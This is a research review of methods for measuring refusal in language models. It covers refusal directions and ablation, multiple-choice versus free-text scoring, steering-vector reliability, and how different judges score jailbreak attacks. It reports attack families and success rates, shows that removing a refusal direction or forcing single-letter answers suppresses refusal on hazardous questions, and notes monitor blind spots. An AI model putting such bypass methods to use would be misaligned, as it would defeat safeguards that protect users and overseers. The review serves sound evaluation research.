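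Kazei studied refusals due to ignorance, which may be less likely than safety refusals to continue once they have begun. Arditi and colleagues' main results also don't depend on the opening alone, because they scored whole responses and used the opening only to choose a direction and filter prompts.

### Where phrase matching fails

Phrase matching is still common. *CircuitSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling model behaviour, describes it as standard practice in refusal research. Phrase matching works best for models that refuse in a few fixed ways.

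Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, are less predictable. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 50 responses that a reasoning version of Llama 8B gave to harmful instructions, then tested two automatic methods.

| Method | Refusals it identified | Compliant responses it identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 36% | 100% | 68% |
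| Llama Guard | 84% | 88% | 86% |

These figures imply 25 refusals and 25 compliant responses, so phrase matching found 9 of the 25 refusals. At that rate, a model that refused everything would appear to comply 64 per cent of the time. The sample is small, but the gap between 9 and 21 is large. Llama Guard detects harm rather than refusal, so it can serve as a refusal classifier here only because every instruction was harmful. On harmless instructions, it would label both refusals and helpful answers as safe.

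The opening probability is also awkward to use for these models because the first token usually begins the reasoning rather than the answer. Yang and colleagues found that the model's refusals depended partly on its written reasoning and partly on its activations, so a metric that covers only the state before the first token would miss some of the mechanism.

Interventions can make phrase matching less reliable too. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a phrase-based scorer with an independent judge on 160 responses across eight intervention strengths. The scorer missed refusals such as a remark that the request perpetuates a harmful stereotype. At the two highest strengths, the model's output broke down into repetition, and the scorer's agreement with the judge fell to 60 and then 50 per cent. The sample contained equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals at each strength, so a scorer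 could reach 50 per cent by giving every response the same label.

When the scorer's errors grow with the strength of the intervention, the curve can bend even if the model's tendency to refuse stays the same. Missing the same share of refusals at every strength would be less of a problem, because a researcher could still trust the shape of the curve.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Even with a perfect refusal score, we could not tell whether the refusal direction represents the harmfulness of a request or the model's refusal to answer it. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful instructions, which the models mostly refused, with harmless ones, which they mostly answered. In the test and validation sets, they also dropped harmful instructions that scored low on the opening metric and harmless ones that scored high. The two groups therefore differ both in how harmful the requests are and in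 how the model responds.

Suppose one activation is 1 when the model represents a request as harmful, and another is 1 when the model is about to refuse.

| Request | Harm activation | Refusal activation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, answered | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, answered | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, refused | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the "harmless, answered" row from the "harmful, refused" row gives (1, 1), a mixture of harmfulness and refusal. To separate them, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model answers or harmless requests that it refuses. Arditi and colleagues accept that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger", and they use "refusal direction" only to describe what it does.

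Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used those mishandled requests in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at two positions in a chat model's prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the few formatting tokens that follow it and mark where the model's turn begins. At each position, they found the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and the centre for answered harmless ones, then checked which centre the mishandled requests were closer to.

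Zhao and colleagues report that, at the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting tokens, they were closer to those for other requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the same shift, from being closer to other harmless requests to being closer to other refused ones. The activations seem to reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and refusal at the later one.

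This gives two directions, one from each position. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Arditi and colleagues took their candidate directions from the tokens after the instruction, so on this account the one they chose should mostly reflect refusal.

Low similarity between the directions doesn't prove that they do different things. Adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests, so researchers who measured only refusal would see the same effect from both and could reasonably conclude that they had found two versions of one refusal mechanism.

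Zhao and colleagues separated them by asking the model about the request instead of asking it to carry it out. They described a harmless request, such as making a cake, and asked whether it could cause harm. The model could answer only "Certainly" or "No".

| Direction added | Response to the request itself | Answer about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | Refuses | "Certainly" |
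| Refusal direction | Refuses | "No" |

The result for the harmfulness direction is the more convincing of the two, because that direction pushed the answer away from "No". If it only made the model refuse, it should have pushed the answer towards "No".

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report that when they used a harmful request in the test, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The direction therefore pushes towards "No" whether or not the request is harmful. That push could hide a change in the model's judgement of the cake request, so an unchanged "No" is weak evidence that the judgement stayed the same.

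A reader commenting on a forum post that shares its title with the paper, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, raised a related problem. One chart labelled the share of "No" answers as a refusal rate, but a model that answers "No" to a question hasn't refused to answer it. The authors confirmed that the chart showed "No" answers and suggested that the direction may work shallowly, by producing words whose negative meaning depends on the context.

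Later work partly supports this account. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the question test and found that the harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23 per cent at first, but none in a stricter test that matched the size of the intervention and included random directions as a control. The paper also examined what refusal depends on in four models. It depended on harm in two, although the evidence for one of them was only correlational, and on moral content more broadly in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

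Whether the refusal direction represents harm or refusal affects how researchers explain jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues found that appending a string of nonsense text to harmful requests lowered Qwen 1.8B's activations along this direction to the level of harmless requests. If the direction represents harm, the string stopped the model from representing the requests as harmful. If it represents refusal, the model may still represent them as harmful but not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found the second pattern for some jailbreaks, in which the refusal reading fell but the harmfulness reading stayed high.

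In both cases, the refusal rate falls. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded requests, points out that the two failures need different remedies. A model that no longer represents the harm needs more or better safety data, while a model that represents the harm but doesn't use that information needs its link to refusal repaired. The paper tried to tell the two apart with a reading of the model's internals, but validated it only by correlation, not by intervening on the activations. Mainly for that reason, it reports behaviour rather than mechanism.

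*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that monitors, including ones that read the model's internal activations, are weakest on the harmful requests that the model answers.

### Eleven refusal directions

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. A request may be too vague, ask for something the model can't do, or assume the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts from four datasets into 11 categories, including these, and computed a separate direction for each category in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

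Then they added each direction in turn and counted refusals with a classifier trained to detect them. Their 200 test prompts were half harmful and half benign, and each model had originally refused 50 per cent of each half. Most directions raised both rates above 90 per cent. By this measure, the directions are nearly interchangeable, and none makes the model better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left the rates almost unchanged, at 50 and 47 per cent.

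Rates so close to 100 per cent can't differ much between directions. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker interventions. Directions from the non-safety categories then raised refusal slightly more gradually but followed the same pattern.

The refusals differed more in wording than in number, and a yes-or-no refusal score doesn't capture wording. Directions from requests that treated the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while directions from safety datasets produced warnings about harm or illegality.

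When Joad and colleagues removed the safety-derived direction, refusals in the safety categories collapsed, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of prompts in four non-safety categories (incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests, and requests that treat the model as human). Those remaining refusals must rely at least partly on something other than that direction. Adding a direction had not revealed this difference between the categories.

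The remaining refusals are better evidence than the collapse in the refusal rate. The models had originally refused all the harmful test prompts, so the rate could only fall.

Joad and colleagues then tested each direction, and one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories, on a single pool of refused prompts.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-derived | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
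| Mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The table gives the share of refusals that became non-refusals. The low figures for the safety-derived direction are hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals in the earlier test, unless safety refusals were a small part of the pool. The high figures for the mixture suggest that the 11 kinds of refusal share a large common component, even though their directions differ.

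Joad and colleagues looked for this component with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small set of features common to the different kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to particular styles or subjects. Each of the 11 directions could therefore be a different mixture of largely shared features.

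*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) shows that similar refusal rates can come from different features. It separated two groups of features in Gemma 2 9B, one associated with unsafe content and the other with the model describing itself. Activating the content group made the model refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions, and activating the self-description group made it refuse 7. With the content group active, the model warned that learning Spanish could be dangerous, whereas with the self-description group active, it said it couldn't personally learn Spanish because it was a language model. Removing features gave weaker evidence, because only removing the content group had an effect clearly different from zero.

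*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar split between refusals due to ignorance and those due to safety. A separate direction for each raised refusal rates and changed the reasons the models gave. Adding a few more dimensions may not be enough to cover every kind of refusal, since *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that up to five dimensions could not capture refusal outside safety contexts in two models.

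### The case for a single direction

The evidence for several directions is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' experiments, which covered only refusals of harmful instructions. The paper's title makes a broader claim than those experiments tested. Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to find the direction.

Within that scope, their result doesn't depend on a single metric. They selected the directions by opening probability, but removing a direction also changed the phrases in finished responses and the labels from a separate harm classifier. Those two measurements are prone to different errors, so an error in one is unlikely to explain the change in both.

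The effect is also specific to the direction. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested eight models, and in each one, shifting activations along the model's own refusal direction raised or lowered refusal depending on the sign. The change ranged from 4 to 39 percentage points, and shifts half as large always had a smaller effect. Shifts of the same size along random directions changed refusal by at most 2 points. Even when enlarged to change the model's output on benign prompts as much as the refusal direction did, measured by KL divergence, the random shifts still affected refusal less in every model.

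Joad and colleagues' results also support a modest version of the single-direction account. Almost any of their directions could raise the refusal rate, and one mixed direction affected most kinds of refusal. A single dimension works well for predicting whether a model will refuse under an intervention, but it is too coarse to explain why the model refuses or how it represents harm.

Even for harmful requests, the effect can depend on the format of the answer, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found with multiple-choice questions, and on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Arditi and colleagues tested models without the refusal direction on 159 harmful requests, using a classifier to count harmful completions. Llama 2 70B gave harmful completions for 62.9 per cent of the requests when its default system prompt was absent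 and 4.4 per cent when it was present.

That prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, but its wording doesn't fully explain the difference. When Arditi and colleagues gave the same prompt to two Qwen models with the refusal direction removed, the models' rates fell by only 4 and 6 points.

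## Multiple-choice scores compared with free-text behaviour

A researcher who uses logit difference to study a broad behaviour such as refusal needs a right token and a wrong one. Multiple-choice questions supply both by listing possible answers under the letters A and B and asking for one of them. Comparing the logits of the two letters takes a single run of the model and no judge, and it works with activation patching and the gradient methods.

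To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to choose an answer and also work out which letter stands for it, a step researchers call symbol binding. Wiegreffe and colleagues isolated this step with very easy questions. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. Every model they tested could reply "yellow" when there were no options, but some did badly when they had to give the letter for yellow.

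A mechanism found with a letter metric can therefore be specific to producing answer letters. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct sometimes first raised the logits of A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the listed letters only in its late layers. Answering in free text doesn't require this switch.

### The likeliest letter and the written answer

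The answer letter to which a model assigns the highest probability may differ from the answer it goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for six chat models on 414 opinion-survey questions, using a classifier to read the written answers. For Llama 2 7B, they differed on up to 66 per cent of questions, compared with 13 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, they differed on 51 and 13 per cent of questions for the same two models.

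Some mismatches arose because the model refused, and others came from the prompt. When the instructions included a sample question with the answer "C", Llama 2 70B's most likely first letter was C about 85 per cent of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly. These models are old, and consistency improved with size, which suggests that newer models are more consistent. But the models could see the options in both cases, and removing them is a much larger change.

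### Hazardous questions with and without options

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* put each question to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in two forms, one with four options and an instruction to output only a letter, and one with no options. Nearly a quarter of the questions needed rewording to make sense without the options, for instance from "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

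Llama answered each free-text question ten times and Qwen eight times. A response counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". By this count, Llama refused about 10 per cent of the time and Qwen about 1 per cent. When given answer options, both models almost always chose a letter, even on questions they had refused in free text. Llama also picked the right letter about as often on the questions it usually refused as on those it never refused, so its WMDP score is little help in predicting which questions it would refuse.

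Llama stopped refusing in multiple choice mainly because of the instruction to reply with a single letter, which gives researchers a clear answer to score, rather than because of the options themselves. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in free text but got right in multiple choice, and varied the instructions while keeping the options. Without the single-letter instruction, the probability that Llama would open with "I", as in "I cannot", was about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three different wordings had the same effect, as did moving the instruction between the system prompt and the user's message.

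Part of that drop is expected, because telling the model to begin with an answer letter makes every other opening less likely, whether or not it is a refusal. The researchers had to look at earlier layers to find out whether the model was still preparing a refusal.

### Reading the layers with a tuned lens

A tuned lens estimates which token a model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. For each layer, researchers train a linear map that converts the residual stream into an estimate of its final value. They then apply the model's output matrix and softmax to get a probability for every token. Training adjusts the map to minimise the KL divergence between these probabilities and the model's final output distribution.

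On multiple-choice prompts, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 of Llama's 32, and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The probability of the refusal token stayed near zero throughout, and the curves looked the same whether or not the model refused the question in free text. On free-text prompts, the refusal token's probability rose gradually in Llama from around layer 11, and it rose much further for questions the model usually refused.

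The researchers trained a separate lens for each format. The multiple-choice lens learned from prompts whose final output is nearly always a letter, so it may have learned to predict letters and ignore weak signs of refusal. A second measurement avoids this problem because it doesn't use the lens. The researchers computed a refusal direction as a difference of means on a different set of prompts, then measured how closely Llama's activations aligned with it at layer 11, before the layer where the letter's probability jumps.

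| Prompts | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless reference prompts | 0.03 |
| Usually refused WMDP questions, multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, free text | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |

In multiple choice, the activations are almost indistinguishable from those for harmless prompts. In free text, their cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about three times as high, but still only about a quarter of the way from the harmless reference to the harmful one, so this direction captures only part of what makes Llama refuse WMDP questions. Cosine similarity also falls when an activation grows in other directions, and a prompt with four options and a format instruction gives the model more to represent. The lower similarity in multiple choice therefore shows that refusal makes up a smaller share of the activation,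 but doesn't by itself show that the refusal component shrank.

Removing the refusal direction lowered the probability of a refusal in free text but left the letter probabilities essentially unchanged in the multiple-choice runs. A researcher who measured the direction's importance by the letter probabilities would wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

### Ablating the heads that produce the letter

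If Llama fails to refuse because it goes straight to an answer letter, disabling the attention heads that produce the letter should restore refusal. The researchers scored each head by how much it directly added to the logits of A, B, C and D, and ablated the ten highest-scoring heads. They then tested the ablated model on held-out questions that Llama usually refused in free text.

Ablating the letter-producing heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of the refusal token from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating ten random heads from the same layers changed little. The letter-producing heads therefore affect the balance between the two tokens, but Llama still gave the correct letter a much higher probability.

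Softmax could account for much of the rise. The researchers chose these heads because they raise the logits of all four letters, so removing them lowers the letters relative to all other tokens. Suppose the letters share 99 per cent of the probability and "I" has 0.75 per cent. Lowering all four letters' logits by 2 would raise "I" to about 5 per cent without changing its own logit. In that case the heads would only have been making the letters more likely than a refusal, without affecting the earlier steps in the model that build up a refusal. Measuring the logit of "I", or comparing "I" with other tokens that aren't letters, would distinguish this explanation from real suppression.

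The effect also depended on the model and the system prompt. In Qwen, the letter persisted under ablation and the refusal token stayed near zero. Qwen's similarities to the refusal direction were close to zero in both formats, but they were measured on only 67 refused questions, and the paper treats them as suggestive at most. Refusal also did not return when the system prompt told the model to output only a letter.

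Every refusal probability in this study is the probability of an opening token. Habibi and colleagues found that this kind of metric did poorly on individual prompts. It looks much better here because of how the responses were labelled. In Llama, 99.5 per cent of refused free-text responses began with "I", compared with 1.7 per cent of the others. The labels came from phrases such as "I cannot", which also begin with "I", so the two measures were bound to agree. Both would count a refusal worded differently as an answer.

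### Safety scores in two formats

Other studies compare the formats by behaviour alone. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found across 14 models that models more often answer harmful requests they refuse in free text when the requests are rewritten as a forced choice among harmful options. Models can still decline in this format. Chen and colleagues point out that in an earlier study by Góral and colleagues, where every option was wrong, models tended to refuse on a small set of safety questions.

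*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and free-text scores on established benchmarks, using 220 questions in both formats and five models available in February 2026. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers. BBQ tests for social bias, and the sycophancy questions test whether a model tends to agree with the user.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free text | Change in points |
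|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Factual recall | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models scored 5 to 20 points better in free text than in multiple choice on all three safety benchmarks. They scored worse in free text on MMLU, probably in part because recognising a right answer is easier than recalling it. The factual-recall result comes from only ten questions, so it is too imprecise to interpret.

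The format also changed which model looked least sycophantic. When the models answered by letter, GPT-5.2 came first, with 57 per cent of its answers free of sycophancy, compared with 42 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In free text, Opus rose to 75 per cent and GPT-5.2 only to 60. Scores may have been higher in free text because a multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering answer, which it would otherwise have to come up with itself.

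These figures compare two procedures that differ in more than answer format. A program extracted the letters, while a language model judged the free text, so a lenient judge could account for some of the gain. Three MMLU questions also still referred to options that had been removed, and leaving them out reduced the MMLU gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered directly. The BBQ gap was larger, at 8.2 points, on the questions that had a definite answer, so it doesn't come only from models hedging in free text when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

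Software that runs a model can change a question's format without the evaluator noticing. Gringras also ran six models inside a program that splits each question into subtasks, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. The program usually dropped the answer options from the subtasks but still required a letter at the end. Safety scores fell by an average of 7.3 points across four benchmarks. On 200 of the questions, restoring the options recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss for four models and none of it for a fifth model. Removing the options lowered scores here because the models still had to answer with a letter.

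### Steering vectors scored by letter

Researchers who steer models rely heavily on the two-letter format. They add a steering vector to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. To compute this vector with the common method of contrastive activation addition, they take many two-option questions, append the letter for the target behaviour to one copy of each question and the other letter to a second copy, and average the differences in activations between the two copies.

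Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, defined two measures for judging the result:

- **Logit-difference propensity** is the logit of the letter for the target behaviour minus the logit of the other letter.
- **Steerability** is how fast the propensity rises as more of the vector is added. The researcher multiplies the vector by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5, records the average propensity at each, and takes the slope of the best-fitting straight line.

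If the propensity is −1, 1 and 3 at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1, steerability is 2. The earlier standard metric was the probability of the target letter, counting only the two options. It ranks answers in the same order as logit difference, but Tan and colleagues expected logit difference to respond more linearly to changes in activations.

Steerability is a slope, so it doesn't show whether the model's answer changed. If the propensity starts at −5, a vector with a steerability of 2 raises it to −3, and the other letter is still about 20 times as likely. A vector with half that steerability could reverse every answer on questions where the two letters were almost equally likely before steering.

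Tan and colleagues measured steerability on 40 datasets in two models and found that averages hid large differences between questions. On several datasets, the vector pushed the propensity in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. Steerability also depended on which letter stood for the target behaviour, so the score partly reflects the vector's effect on the choice of letter. The vector worked better when the target answer was B on a dataset about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and when it was A on one about self-awareness. This happened even though the training questions had used both letters equally.

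### The objection from open-ended text

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, criticised researchers for assuming that a vector that changes which answer letter a model picks will also change what it writes. They steered Llama 2 7B towards corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change to its programming that made its tone more formal. The steered model chose to authorise the change when given two options, but when asked without options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

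In a broader test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts for each of three kinds of behaviour, had GPT-4 write one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that showed its opposite, and measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. Steering towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, made both kinds of continuation less likely. On the quarter of samples where the unsteered model was least inclined to be myopic, the score for myopic continuations fell by 0.02 and the score for patient ones fell by 0.05. Measuring only the difference between the two scores would have hidden both drops, and the 0.03 shift towards myopia would have counted as a success.

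Pres and colleagues didn't want to rely on generated text alone either. In one case the steered model wrote that it would wait a year for a better car, which looks like a failure, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 at the deciding word, so another run could easily have produced the opposite choice. Their own method measures the probability the model assigns to sentences that GPT-4 wrote, which may be unlike anything the model would write itself.

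### Do the best methods stay the best?

A score based on answer-letter probabilities could be a poor measure of how strongly a steering vector affects free text and still be useful for finding the best method. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared four ways of computing a steering vector for seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The average difference used in contrastive activation addition ranked first by letter probability for all seven. They then had GPT-4 rate free-text responses from 1 to 10 for the target behaviour, and recorded how much higher the rating was when they added the vector than when they subtracted it.

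The table compares the average difference with the method whose free-text results were closest to its own, a vector taken from a classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of answer.

| Behaviour | Letter probability, average difference | Letter probability, classifier | Change in rating, average difference | Change in rating, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 69% | 42% | 0.22 | −0.10 |
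| Corrigibility | 86% | 79% | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 65% | 54% | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 88% | 79% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 65% | 40% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 62% | 43% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 64% | 56% | 0.44 | 2.52 |

In free text, the average difference came first for four behaviours and second for the other three, so the ranking was largely the same as on the multiple-choice questions, but the sizes of the effects were not. For refusal, the letter probability was 88 per cent with the vector added and 23 per cent with it subtracted, but the rating of free-text responses changed by only 0.4 points.

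The free-text ranking also depends on how you summarise the results. The average difference wins more often, but the classifier produces a larger average change in rating (about 1.7 points against 1.1), mostly because of its large effect on corrigibility. Im and Li also computed new vectors from free-text answers for this test, so their result supports using letter scores to choose a method, but it doesn't show that a vector built and tuned on letters will work in free text.

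### Recent tests of steering reliability

Much of the recent work on when steering succeeds still measures success on single tokens. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) predicts how much steering changes the probability of one target token, such as the next word in a factual sentence. The predictor is how often the correct token ranks first when the model's output matrix is applied to an intermediate layer. Across 24 pairs of concepts, this frequency had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

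Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured steering on 36 two-option datasets by the change in logit-difference propensity and the share of questions on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. Steering was more reliable on datasets where the training activations for the two answers were well separated along the steering direction. Neither study scored longer responses, so neither tested whether its predictor works for them.

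In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) extended Braun's measure of separation to free text. This measure is the distance between the two groups' averages along the steering direction, divided by their typical spread. They used it to choose which layers to test for steering in three models, instead of trying all 22 candidates. Testing only the three layers with the best separation recovered a median of 97 per cent of the best possible improvement in letter accuracy. In free text, with vectors built from free-text responses, it recovered 90 to 100 per cent.

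The same geometry was much less useful for predicting whether steering would work on a particular prompt. It could predict this for multiple-choice letters on datasets whose two groups were well separated, but its predictions for free text were inconsistent across behaviours and models.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) is the most direct test of whether settings tuned on answer letters also work on free text. Raj chose the layer and strength for each vector by the probability of the target letter, subject to a limit on lost accuracy in general-knowledge tests. With these settings fixed, the average gain was 12.4 percentage points on new multiple-choice questions, compared with 12.5 on the questions used to choose them. Raj then applied some of the same settings to 24 free-text prompts for each of three behaviours in four models. A language model that didn't know which responses came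 from steered models rated each response from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. It could reduce refusal but not increase it, and it slightly increased hallucination in both directions. A multiple-choice score can therefore be highly repeatable on new questions of the same type and still fail to predict free-text behaviour.

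Some steered models also produced responses that were still running after 4,096 tokens, and Raj had to discard the 12 of 288 sets that contained at least one. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven of them when it was steered away from refusal. A metric based on one token cannot detect this problem. Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings and used only 24 prompts per behaviour, so the small differences for refusal and hallucination are less certain than the large one for sycophancy.

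### What a letter can measure

The answer letter has an advantage over free text for measuring knowledge, because a refusal hides what a model knows. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B's written answers refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios. The model failed the section completely when scored on those answers, but its first-token probabilities still showed which options it favoured. A high score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, is good evidence that someone could extract that knowledge from the model. The score is misleading if an evaluator uses it to judge how the model would respond to a user who asks the same question.

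For behaviours such as sycophancy, a letter score measures a preference between two answers that someone else wrote. That preference can be informative. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, reports that its scores correlate with the safety of generated text, and Raj's sycophancy results suggest a similar link. But the score doesn't show whether the model would have come up with either answer itself, whether it would have refused, or whether it would have acted on its choice over the next few hundred words.

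The evidence on steering suggests using letter scores to narrow down the options before testing them in free text. Letter scores take little enough compute to compare dozens of layers and strengths, and the ranking of methods at least partly holds in free text. But the size of the effect often changes, so a researcher who wants to claim that a vector controls refusal has to generate responses and read them.

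## Jailbreak evaluations scored by different judges

Jailbreak studies produce far more responses than people can read, so they usually rely on an automated judge. The attack success rate depends on the judge's definition of success, its error rate and the number of attempts the attacker gets at each request.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight families of attack on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests for each. They scored the responses with three judges. The first was a keyword judge, which counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a rubric judge, a general model following written instructions. The table gives the success rate over all 150 combinations of request and model.

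| Attack family | Keyword judge | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Iterative refinement | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Worked examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
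| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first among the jailbreaks under the keyword judge and the classifier, but last under the rubric judge. It worked less well than asking directly in English when scored by the rubric.

Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier's selection step had picked for the translation attack. In 31 of them, Vicuna only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, it returned a sentence describing such a letter. The classifier counted 40 of Vicuna's 50 requests as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were just translations.

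The rubric judge isn't always the strictest. For the fictional scenarios, it found 56 successes and the classifier found none. The keyword judge isn't always the most lenient, either. For persuasion on Vicuna, it counted 46 requests as successes and the rubric judge counted all 50, presumably because some responses contained both a refusal phrase and useful help.

These figures don't show which judge is right, because nobody labelled the responses independently. The judges may define success differently, or they may share a definition and make different mistakes. They also didn't always score the same response. When an attack produced several responses, the keyword judge counted it as a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase, the classifier judged one response chosen by a separate scorer, and the rubric judge used the highest score it gave.

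The study is also limited because it ran the experiment only once and two of its three models date from 2023. Some attacks got one response per request while another got up to 25, so the table isn't a fair ranking of attacks under any judge. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't validate the rubric judge on these responses. That judge used Qwen3-30B, which had also written the prompts for the persuasion attack, the top-ranked attack under the rubric judge.

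### A rubric for useful answers

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced the rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* to measure how much a response would help an attacker. They had tried to reproduce an earlier finding that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43 per cent of the time, but the responses they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Their judge answers three questions about each response and combines the answers as follows:

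score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge also rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the program rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does a response that complies but has no content.

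Souly and colleagues compared this judge with seven others on 1,361 responses, each rated by five people. The responses came from 17 jailbreaks and four models, one of which had been trained to answer harmful requests. For some of the judges, the table shows how far the average score was above or below the human average, with scores running from 0 to 1. It also shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

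| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained version | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Keyword matching correlated negatively with human ratings, so it tended to give higher scores to the jailbreaks that people thought were worse. If it had overestimated every jailbreak by the same amount, its ranking would still have been correct.

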